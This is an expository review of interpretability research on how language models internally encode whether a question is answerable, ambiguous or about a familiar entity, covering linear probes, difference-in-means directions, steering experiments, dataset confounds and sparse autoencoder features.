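# Internal signals of answerability, ambiguity and entity familiarity in language models

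## What the three signals are and how researchers look for them

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes the whole question before it writes the first token. The numbers it computes along the way carry information about whether the question has an answer, whether it could mean more than one thing, and whether it concerns a person or thing that appeared in the model's training data. Researchers can read this information with fairly simple statistics. They care about it because models often answer when they should not. A model asked where a nonexistent athlete was born may reply "I don't know", or it may invent a birthplace.

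Some researchers study why a model sometimes answers a question even when its internal activations indicate that the question is unanswerable. Others, mostly in work from 2026, study how many such signals there are. Each kind of problematic question may produce its own signal, or all of them may produce one general "cannot answer" signal.

### Three properties of a question

A question is answerable if the passage, the problem or human knowledge determines an answer. "Sam buys four apples and pays with a ten-dollar bill. How much change does he get?" is unanswerable because the price of the apples is missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a question can be unanswerable: the question omits necessary information, as here; the accompanying passage omits it; or nobody knows the answer. The paper's example of the third is "Did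 we invent math or discover it?"

An ambiguous question has several reasonable readings with different answers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" One film with that title came out in 1967 and another in 2006, and writing "the 2006 film" removes the ambiguity.

Entity familiarity is how strongly a model's internal numbers indicate that a name appeared in its training data. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares "When was the player LeBron James born?" with the same question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Familiarity depends on the model as well as the question, so researchers have to establish it for each model. Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name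 as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

The three properties come apart easily:

| Question | Has an answer? | Ambiguous? | Familiar name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was LeBron James born? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When did Michael Jordan retire from basketball? | Yes, one per reading | Yes, he retired three times | Yes |
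| What did Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday? | No, nobody knows | No | Yes |
| When was the player Wilson Brown born? | No, he does not exist | No | No |
| The same, after a story that gives his birth date | Yes | No | No |

Experiments do not always separate the three properties. To study the limits of a model's knowledge, Itai and colleagues swap a real novel for an invented one, as in "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The name is unfamiliar and the question has no answer, so a signal found this way could reflect either property. Some failures also fall outside all three properties. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asks Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The question is clear and the answer, Rod Steiger, is on record, but the model confidently names someone else.

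In most of these cases, a model should abstain by declining to answer, replying that it does not know, or asking what the user meant. Abstention differs from safety refusal, in which a model declines because a request is harmful. It also differs from recognizing the problem. A recognition signal marks a property of the prompt, whether or not the model acts on it, while an abstention signal marks or drives the decision not to answer.

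### Where the signals sit

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers that update them, and converts the last list into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

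Each layer adds to the list it receives and does not replace it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the activation h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention part of each layer brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, transforms that token's information and often retrieves facts. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, something that layer 10 adds can still be present at layer 25, and researchers can add their own vector to it.

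Most studies take the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on the whole question before the model has written any of the answer. Kazei's small Qwen model has 28 layers, so each question gives 29 activations of 2,048 numbers each, including the one that enters the first layer. Ferrando and colleagues instead look for familiarity at the last token of the name. A difference between two signals may therefore only reflect the token position and layer that each researcher chose.

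### Reading a property from activations

The usual tools rely on the assumption that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along it means "more unanswerable" or "more familiar". Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A linear probe is the most common tool. The researcher labels several hundred questions, collects their activations, and fits one weight for each number in the list. The probe's score for a new question is

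score = w · h + b

where w holds the weights, b is a constant and the dot means "multiply matching numbers and add them up". The technique is about a decade old; *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces it to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. A high score on questions held back from training shows that the property is present in the activations in a simple form. A low one proves little, since a different layer or a more flexible probe might still find it.

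Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is more common than the other. On Kazei's test set, Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions and got 402 wrong, so a detector that always predicts that the model will answer wrongly is right 73% of the time. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A detector that always makes the same prediction gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Some probes score well below 0.5, which means they rank the cases backwards.

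A simpler way to find a direction is the difference in means. For answerability it is

d = mean of h over unanswerable questions − mean of h over answerable questions

Projecting a new activation onto d gives a score, and applying a threshold to that score gives a detector. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that such a detector does slightly worse than the strongest alternative on the dataset used for training, but better on other datasets. The method needs little data, as Itai and colleagues compute each direction from 64 pairs of questions.

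The two methods can find different directions, so it is imprecise to speak of "the" answerability direction. On the same data, Kazei's probe direction and difference in means were 63 degrees apart. The difference in means connects the centres of the two groups, and in this case it ran along an axis on which the activations vary a great deal regardless of answerability. A probe can use axes with less variation that separate the individual questions better.

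Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a model with 2,560 numbers per activation, Itai and colleagues found that random directions have cosines within about 0.02 of zero with the directions they study. A cosine of 0.1 is well beyond chance, though it means that only 1% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Two estimates of the same signal are unlikely to have a cosine of exactly 1. When Kamiński and colleagues computed a direction from each half of the same dataset, the two directions were 14 to 29 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.97 to 0.87.

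The cosine between two directions also depends on how the axes are scaled, and nothing about a model determines the right scale. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. When Kamiński and colleagues rescaled the activations so that they varied equally along every axis, a gap between kinds of unanswerable question that had appeared in all six of their models shrank or reversed.

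Probes and differences in means both need labels, but a sparse autoencoder is trained without them. It is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers then search the dictionary for features that track the property they are studying. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known names that activated it, subtracted the share of unknown names that did, and judged the feature by its worst result across players, films, cities and songs. This method can find a signal that nobody thought to label. Its weakness is that features in the dictionary can duplicate or absorb one another, as Barez and colleagues note.

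### A readable property need not be a used one

None of these tools shows that the model uses the property. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer is 0 or 1, and a model gives the first option a score of 0 and the second a score equal to the right answer minus 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model picks the first option every time, even though anyone who reads the second score can get the right answer by adding 2.

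Real models also behave this way. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data, where a grammatical feature such as tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered the feature about equally well from both.

To test for use, researchers intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

new h = h + α · d

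With an "unanswerable" direction, the model should abstain more when α is positive and less when it is negative. A consistent change is evidence that the direction influences behaviour. Researchers can also project the direction out of the activation, but if behaviour then stays the same, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Steering results can also be misleading. The steering vectors are often large, and in one set of experiments Ferrando and colleagues used one about twice as long as the activation itself. Itai and colleagues found that their strongest setting made more than 10% of responses break down into repetition or similar failures, though random directions of equal size had no systematic effect. Kazei tested three candidate refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B that lay 50 to 81 degrees apart. Each replaced most of the confident wrong answers with the opening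 words of a refusal, but only about a third of these became full refusals. Kazei then forced the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, and again about a third became full refusals. So different directions can have similar steering effects, and successful steering may affect the first words of the answer more than any judgment about the question.

### When a probe learns the dataset

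Suppose a researcher takes answerable questions from a trivia quiz and unanswerable ones from a philosophy forum. A probe that separates them perfectly may have learned only to recognize the style of philosophy questions. Style is a confound here because it varies with answerability and could by itself explain the probe's accuracy.

This happens with standard test sets. SelfAware and KUQ both take their answerable questions from ordinary fact quizzes, while their unanswerable questions were written separately. Kamiński and colleagues trained a lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of the questions and has no access to any model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on each set. It also scored about 0.9 when trained on one set and tested on the other. Wording alone can therefore produce good transfer to a new dataset, which is usually taken as evidence that a probe has found something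 real. Kazei describes a similar problem with dates. If the hard questions all concern events after the model's training data ends, a probe meant to predict the model's errors may just detect that the question mentions 2025.

A probe's score therefore means little until one knows what the wording alone would give. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor and proposes reporting how much of the distance from the floor to the best achievable score a probe covers:

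share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to well-known probes. Some probes predicted a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chat model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but predictions from the words of the conversation alone reached 0.92 to 0.98. Probes for a named place's location improved more on their text baseline, closing 63% to 77% of the gap left by predictions from the name's spelling alone.

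A better remedy is to build the dataset so that a classifier cannot predict the label from wording alone. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the property under study, such as a math problem with and without one needed quantity. On two minimal-pair datasets, the word-only classifier of Kamiński and colleagues fell to 0.24 and 0.48, while probes on activations still worked. The 0.24 is probably due to the classifier being trained on one member of a pair and tested on the other, which has the opposite label. Itai and colleagues make their pairs from templates in which only one slot changes. Directions from these pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from separately collected questions.

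Minimal pairs don't remove every confound, because the slot still changes and invented names may share qualities that real ones lack. Comparing two kinds of abstention requires even more matching. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, use sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format: one that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable counterpart for each.

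It also helps to test probes on deliberately misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this with probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right 94% of the time and a word-counting classifier 83%. On misleading requests, accuracy fell to 60% for the probes and 39% for the classifier. The probes detected more than the wording, but still depended on it a good deal.

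### One signal, several, or several that meet

We can state three hypotheses about how a model represents answerability, ambiguity and familiarity. It may have one shared signal that responds to any question it cannot properly answer. It may have separate signals, each with its own route to abstention. Or it may have separate recognition signals that feed a common abstention signal.

The last has a precedent in research on safety refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS encodes "this request is harmful" and "refuse" along nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.16.

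| Hypothesis | Probe transfer between kinds | Cosine similarity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared signal | Almost as good as on the probe's own kind | About what two halves of one dataset give | Subtracting any of the directions reduces abstention on every kind |
| Separate signals | Near 0.5 | Near 0 | Subtracting a direction reduces abstention on its own kind only |
| Separate recognition, common abstention | Partial, and different from layer to layer | In between | Subtracting the common part reduces abstention on every kind; subtracting a recognition signal affects its own |

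The steering column includes subtracting a direction because adding one is a weak test. Suppose a model has a completely separate ambiguity signal that leads to abstention. Adding that signal to a question about an unknown athlete will still make the model abstain more, because ambiguity alone is enough reason to abstain. Subtracting it should leave the athlete just as unknown to the model, so the model should still abstain, unless the signals for ambiguity and unfamiliarity share something.

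How a researcher sorts the questions also affects what a direction measures. Subtracting activations on clear questions from activations on ambiguous ones should give a direction that mostly reflects recognition of ambiguity, provided the model answered all the questions. If it declined the ambiguous ones, the direction also reflects the decision to abstain, and two such directions may overlap only because both reflect that decision. It is unclear, too, whether recognition comes before the decision. For knowledge and safety refusals, Son and colleagues propose that a shared commitment to refuse forms first and later layers add the specific reason.

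A toy model shows how the three signals can be partly shared and partly distinct. Suppose an activation has four numbers, and an ordinary question sits at (0, 0, 0, 0). An unanswerable question shifts the activation by (1, 1, 0, 0), an ambiguous one by (1, 0, 1, 0), and an unfamiliar name by (1, 0, 0, 1). Each shift has length √2, and any two have a dot product of 1, so every pair has a cosine of 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. If the first number represents "abstain" and the other three represent reasons to abstain, half of each shift's squared length comes from the shared "abstain" component and half from its own reason.

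A detector that uses (1, 1, 0, 0) gives unanswerable questions an average score of 2, ambiguous ones 1 and ordinary ones 0. If each number has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the detector's AUROC is about 0.98 for unanswerable questions and 0.84 for ambiguous ones. One author could call that good transfer and another a sharp drop. A fixed cutoff of 1, halfway between the ordinary and unanswerable averages, would do much worse on ambiguous questions than the 0.84 suggests. It would miss half of them because their average score is also 1.

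Steering subtracts (1, 1, 0, 0) from the ambiguous question at (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0, −1, 1, 0). The "abstain" number is now zero, so the model answers, although the mark of ambiguity has not changed.

The toy example also shows that a measure of the common part can overstate it. Son and colleagues scale two directions to length 1 and project them onto the line halfway between them. For a pair with a cosine of 0.5, each projection is 0.87, but only 0.71 of each direction lies along the shared "abstain" number. Two perpendicular directions, which share nothing, would still score 0.71.

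The cosines also don't show that the first number represents "abstain". It could represent a habit of phrasing that all three sets of bad questions share, perhaps because the same language model wrote them. If so, the cosines would still be 0.5 and the detector would transfer just as well, but subtracting the first number wouldn't change how often the model abstains.

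## Signals that a question has no answer in the passage or the problem

In a reading test, the model gets a passage and a question. These tests are convenient for looking for an answerability signal because whether the question has an answer depends only on the passage, not on what the model remembers from training. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, used such tests to study whether models that invent an answer still encode that none exists. Most later work on the signal builds on this paper.

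### The first probes

Slobodkin and colleagues used three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 contains more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like answerable ones (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018, *Know What You Don't Know*). Natural Questions consists of real Google queries and Wikipedia paragraphs. MuSiQue contains questions that need facts from several paragraphs, such as who was married to a president born in a certain state. To get unanswerable cases from the last two, Slobodkin and colleagues gave the model a paragraph close in meaning to the question that did not answer it.

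They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Their linear probe was a logistic regression trained on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. Its input was the last layer's activation at the first token the model generated. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on that token's non-contextual embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before any layer has added information from other tokens. The results for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, are typical of the three models they tested. F1 ranges from 0 to 100. The last row is calculated from the number of questions of each type.

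| Detector | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies, plain prompt | 46 | 14 | 7 |
| The model's own replies, prompt that mentions abstaining | 92 | 84 | 67 |
| Probe on the last layer, plain prompt | 90 | 87 | 78 |
| Probe on the non-contextual embedding | 39 | 42 | 15 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 67 | 82 | 57 |

With the plain prompt, the model answered most of the unanswerable questions, yet the probe could still identify them, so it wasn't just detecting that the model was about to abstain. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the model's replies identified unanswerable questions nearly as well as the probe did on two of the datasets. But this change also lowered the F1 of answers to answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the three models.

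Two of these comparisons are weaker than they look. In the Natural Questions test set, 69% of the questions are unanswerable, so labelling every question unanswerable scores 82, and the probe's 87 is a small gain. The embedding baseline is also easy to beat, because it uses only one token and has no information about the passage or the question. Its failure shows that the signal arises inside the network, but the signal could still reflect something superficial about the text.

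Transfer between datasets is better evidence that probes don't rely on a dataset-specific cue. A probe trained on one dataset lost accuracy on the other two but stayed well above the embedding baseline. Kamiński and colleagues also found transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue in 2026 models, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90.

Slobodkin and colleagues also found traces of the signal in answers that the models generated but did not return. Beam search keeps several candidate answers as it generates text, then returns the most probable one. The researchers checked the other candidates, and whenever one acknowledged that the question had no answer, they replaced the top answer with "unanswerable". With three candidates per question, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 50 to 65. Keeping more candidates produced more such replies. Some increase is expected, since a longer list has more chances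 to include one, but the same replacement lowered scores on answerable questions by at most about 9 points.

Finally, they tested whether the model uses the signal by changing the last-layer activation just enough that no linear classifier could recover answerability from it. Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 then fell from 50 to 31, while the share of answerable questions it got exactly right fell from 87% to 82%. This result covers only one model on one dataset. The last layer also feeds directly into the probabilities for the next word, so the experiment shows that this part of the activation affects the first word of the reply, but gives little evidence about what earlier layers do with it.

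### A direction chosen by its effect on abstention

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva looked for the signal in the middle of the network and chose it by its effect on the model's output. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose documents are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. Each dataset supplied 4,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. The prompt told the model to check whether the passage answers the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it does not.

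The method has three steps:

1. Compute the difference in means at every layer, for each of the fixed tokens that a chat model's template inserts between the user's message and the reply. Each combination of layer and token gives one candidate direction.
2. Add each candidate to the activations for a separate set of questions, at the layer and token it came from, and measure how much more likely the model becomes to begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". Keep the candidate with the largest effect.
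3. Scale that direction to length 1 and use it as a detector, with a threshold chosen on questions with known labels.

The measure in the second step is the average log-odds of the token "un":

steering score = mean of log[ p("un") / (1 − p("un")) ]

If a candidate raises the probability of "un" on a question from 0.3 to 0.9, the log-odds of "un" rise from −0.85 to 2.20. The third step uses the threshold that comes closest to flagging every unanswerable question and no answerable ones.

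This procedure favours a signal for abstaining over one purely for recognising unanswerable questions, because it selects the direction that best makes the model say "unanswerable". That direction may not be the one that best separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The averages in the first step also mix the two signals, since Llama abstained under this prompt on 42% to 89% of the unanswerable test questions, depending on the dataset.

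### From a prompt to a score

A SQuAD passage says that Norman architecture in England came after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic. The question is "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" The passage mentions Early Gothic but does not say what followed it, so the correct reply is "unanswerable".

The researcher puts the instruction, passage and question into Llama's chat template and runs the model up to layer 16, where the activation at the last template token is a list of 4,096 numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there were only four, with these invented values:

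- mean over unanswerable training questions: (3, 0, 2, 1)
- mean over answerable training questions: (1, 0, 1, −1)
- difference: (2, 0, 1, 2), which has length 3
- direction scaled to length 1: (2/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3)

The average unanswerable question then scores 3.33 and the average answerable one 0.33, so a threshold of about 1.8 separates them. If the architecture question has the activation (2.5, 1, 2, 0.5), its score is

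(2/3 × 2.5) + (0 × 1) + (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 2.67

The score is above 1.8, so the detector classifies the question as unanswerable. The second number in the activation does not affect the score because the two training means have the same second number.

If MuSiQue's multi-paragraph prompts raised every score by 2, the average answerable question would score 2.33 and the same detector would flag it as unanswerable, even though unanswerable questions would still score 3 points higher. Something like this happened in Llama. With its original threshold, the SQuAD direction caught 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but let through only 16% of the answerable ones. With the same direction and a threshold chosen on MuSiQue, both figures were 77%.

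### How well the direction carries over

A trained classifier did slightly better than the direction on the direction's own dataset. Lavi and colleagues report F1 scores, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, of 87 for the classifier and 84 for the direction in Llama, and 88 and 82 in Gemma. Both methods often did better than the model's own replies. On RepLiQA, for example, Llama's direction flagged 96% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama abstained on 42%.

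On unfamiliar datasets the order usually reversed. These are the average F1 scores in Llama on SQuAD 2.0, for detectors trained on each dataset:

| Trained on | Classifier | Direction, original threshold | Direction, threshold reset on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| RepLiQA | 64 | 81 | 81 |
| Natural Questions | 72 | 80 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 44 | 51 | 83 |

In the last column, the results hardly depend on which dataset the direction came from. However, the comparison with the classifier is uneven, because only the direction got a new threshold, which required labelled questions from the target dataset. The classifier's scores may have shifted in the same way, so a new threshold might have helped it too. With the original thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of 12 transfers in each model. New thresholds raised this to 11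 in Llama and 10 in Gemma. These results suggest that the four datasets share a direction that ranks their questions similarly, but that no single cutoff works for all of them.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found less consistent transfer with different test data. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2's activations for 2,000 SQuAD questions, and also searched a sparse autoencoder for single features that tracked answerability. The probes were right on 85% to 90% of SQuAD questions and the best feature on about 80%. At layer 31, both also did well on small sets of equations in which a needed variable might have no value. The probes did badly on questions about the age of a person named in a short article, who was either a celebrity such as Gerard Butler or someone unknown.

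That failure is less of a problem for a passage-based signal than it first appears, because the article never gives the age and the label therefore depends on whether the model recognizes the person. A probe for missing passage information has no particular reason to detect recognition, so its failure is slight evidence that answerability and familiarity are different signals. The single-feature results are more worrying for the method. Good features existed for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but searching on SQuAD did not find them, and combining several SQuAD features did not help.

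### What adding and removing the direction does

Lavi and colleagues also steered the models by adding α times the unit-length direction at the chosen layer and token. At α = 2, averaged over datasets, the models abstained on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones, even though the passage contained the answers to the latter.

At α = −2, they abstained on 19% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones. Without steering, they abstained on about 64% of the unanswerable questions in the test sets with the same prompt. Subtracting the direction removed most of the abstention, which suggests that the models rely on this part of the activation when they abstain, though the remaining abstentions may have another cause.

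Neither result shows that steering changed any assessment of the passage, since the selection step favours a direction that only makes the model say "unanswerable". The detection scores are evidence that the direction also tracks whether the question is answerable. On RepLiQA, it flagged more than twice as many unanswerable questions as the model declined, so it must carry information about questions that the model went on to answer.

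### Questions that no passage could settle

Lavi and colleagues then applied the passage-trained directions, unchanged, to questions without a passage. One set, SelfAware, includes questions that are unanswerable because scientists have not agreed on an answer, the answer is a matter of taste or imagination, or the question is philosophical. The directions reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware with a new threshold and 46 to 57 with the old one. On CREPE, a set of forum questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, they reached only 59 to 62 with a new threshold.

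The SelfAware result calls for caution because the wording of the dataset's questions reveals a lot about whether they are answerable. Lavi's directions were trained without SelfAware questions, so they could not have been fitted directly to that vocabulary. The wording could still have improved the result if answerable and unanswerable questions in the passage datasets differ in a similar but weaker way.

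CREPE is a harder test because both kinds of question come from the same forum and period. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that words alone give an AUROC of only 0.59 there. Wagner also computed difference-in-means directions from CREPE itself in five models, and these reached 0.74 to 0.78. The models evidently encode something about false assumptions. The passage-trained directions seem to capture only part of it, although F1 and AUROC are not directly comparable.

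### Mathematics with missing information

A math problem can be unanswerable because it leaves out a necessary quantity or definition. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, handle such problems. One problem is to find the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with no definition of the operation ⊗.

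Most of their problems come from SUM, a dataset of competition problems made unanswerable by, for example, deleting a key fact, introducing ambiguity, adding an impossible condition or removing the question. They also used UMWP, a set of simpler word problems. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On SUM's unanswerable problems, the models did so between 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the time. Otherwise they made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. In one response to the ⊗ problem, the model wrote that information might be missing, then raised the possibility that the operation was associative, and never reached an answer.

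The probe of Liu and colleagues differs from the passage probes in two ways. It reads the output of a layer's attention part before that output joins the residual stream. It also reads tokens from the model's own reasoning, where the passage probes read the end of the prompt or the start of the reply. The researchers trained one probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, with 1,000 randomly chosen reasoning tokens per problem. To score a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far:

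score after T tokens = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

where pₜ is the probability of "unanswerable" that the probe gives at token t. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and in most cases passed 80% by the end. Over the full reasoning, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, though the probe had never trained on UMWP.

These numbers could also reflect what the model has already written. If it writes "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information" halfway through its reasoning, a probe on later tokens could be detecting that sentence. This would explain the rise in accuracy during reasoning just as well as a growing internal signal would.

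The reproduction by Kamiński and colleagues largely answers the objection, because they used the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B they got AUROCs of 0.871 on SUM and 0.948 on UMWP, against 0.912 and 0.926 in the original. The comparison is inexact because they trained a separate probe for each dataset, but most of the signal is clearly present before the reasoning starts. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports a similar direction for impossible mathematics and code prompts, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°.

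Liu and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to intervene during reasoning. When its score passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction not to make assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything was missing. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this raised abstention on unanswerable SUM problems from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 70% to 67%. They also tried repeatedly prompting the model for an interim answer and intervening when that answer was "I don't know", but this raised abstention only to 42%. The activations therefore revealed more than the interim answers did. Because the inserted text instructed the model to abstain, this experiment cannot show that the model acts on the signal by itself.

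### Layers and tokens

The studies report the signal in different places, largely because they looked in different places and chose layers by different rules.

| Study | Token | Layer | Reason for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues | First generated token | Last | Fixed in advance |
| Lavi and colleagues | Template tokens just before the reply | 16 of 32 in Llama, 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma | Largest effect on abstention |
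| Heindrich and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | 20 and 31 | Sparse autoencoders were available there |
| Liu and colleagues | Average over the reasoning | 17 to 30, depending on the model | Best result on validation problems |

Lavi's rule probably favours the middle of the network regardless of what the later layers contain. A vector added near the end has few layers left in which to change the reply, and one added near the beginning may have little to act on. Slobodkin and colleagues could still read the information from the last layer with a probe. The best layer for detection is not sharply defined either. In Qwen3.5-9B, Kamiński and colleagues found that the layer with the best average score moved from 20 to 29 when they added two datasets to the average.

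The choice of token also matters. Slobodkin and colleagues got worse results from averaging over all generated tokens than from using only the first. In Gemma, Lavi's method selected the last template token for three datasets and the fourth from last for MuSiQue. Together, the results show that the signal can be read from roughly the middle of the network to its end, when the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to reply.

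### What the probe may be reading instead

A probe might succeed on passages by detecting how closely the question matches the passage. For example, a paragraph about beer pumps almost certainly doesn't answer a question about the Norman conquest, and a model could detect the difference in topic without working out whether the paragraph contains the answer.

SQuAD 2.0's design guards against this. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), the crowdworkers had to write unanswerable questions that were on the paragraph's topic and mentioned something named in it. The architecture question, for example, uses "architecture" and "Early Gothic", which both occur in the passage. To score it correctly, the model has to detect that the passage gives what came before Early Gothic but not what came after.

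The versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue that Slobodkin and Lavi used control less well for word overlap between question and passage. The unanswerable passage is the closest one to the question that lacks the answer, but the passage with the answer may well be closer still. Neither paper includes a baseline that measures overlap directly. The word-only classifier of Kamiński and colleagues failed on MuSiQue pairs that share the same question, but this doesn't rule out overlap as a cue, because the classifier adds up one weight per word and can't check whether the question's words recur in the passage.

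A question's wording also helps predict whether it is answerable. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) trained a model to predict answerability from the question alone. It was right 63% of the time on SQuAD 2.0 and more than 70% on the original Natural Questions, where unanswerable questions arose naturally. Probes do much better than 63% on SQuAD, so wording can explain only part of their success there.

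The equivalent worry for mathematics is that editing a problem leaves traces. Deleting a fact makes the problem shorter, and deleting the question makes it end abruptly. A classifier that counts words fails on SUM's pairs, but a language model can detect that a text seems cut off without determining that the problem has no solution.

Detectors' errors give some idea of what they respond to. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of their direction's errors on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and judged 53 to be real failures of the direction and 26 to be wrong labels. One question labeled unanswerable asked where the ileum is located, next to a passage that calls it the final part of the small intestine. The direction scored the question as answerable, which is arguably right. Another asked "Who was a MAC agent?" when the passage mentioned an MCA agent. The direction also scored this question as answerable,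 as if it contained a typing error. A detector of exact word overlap should have flagged the question, but a detector of general topic similarity would have made the same mistake. Separating topic similarity from answerability would require both passages that closely match the question but lack the answer and passages that give the answer in quite different words.

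## How recognizing a name switches answering on or off

A model can establish from the text alone that a passage or math problem lacks the information needed for an answer. It can't do so for "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", because the question is complete and consistent, and its only flaw is that no such player exists. A model that answers this question for LeBron James but abstains for Wilson Brown must distinguish them by name.

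Ferrando and colleagues found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that activate on familiar or unfamiliar names and can change whether the model answers. Researchers at Anthropic then traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which abstaining is the default and a familiar name turns it off. Later tests confirm that models have a familiarity signal, but results conflict on how much the models rely on it.

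### Features that fire on known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, along with facts about each, such as a player's birthplace and teams or a film's director and cast. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got none right. This rule is bound to mislabel some names, because a model can get a fact about an unfamiliar person right by chance, or have learned a lot about a person but not the facts that Wikidata lists.

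The separation score of a sparse autoencoder feature is the difference between how often it fires on known and unknown names. For example, a feature that fires on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would have a separation of 0.6 for players. A feature's overall score is its lowest across players, films, cities and songs, so if this one scored 0.5 on films and cities but 0.2 on songs, its overall score would be 0.2. The researchers picked the feature with the highest overall score, so that a feature that works only for athletes would not be selected. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of the tokens in random text.

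In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation between known and unknown names rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that separated them for all four types of name were also in the middle layers. The known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

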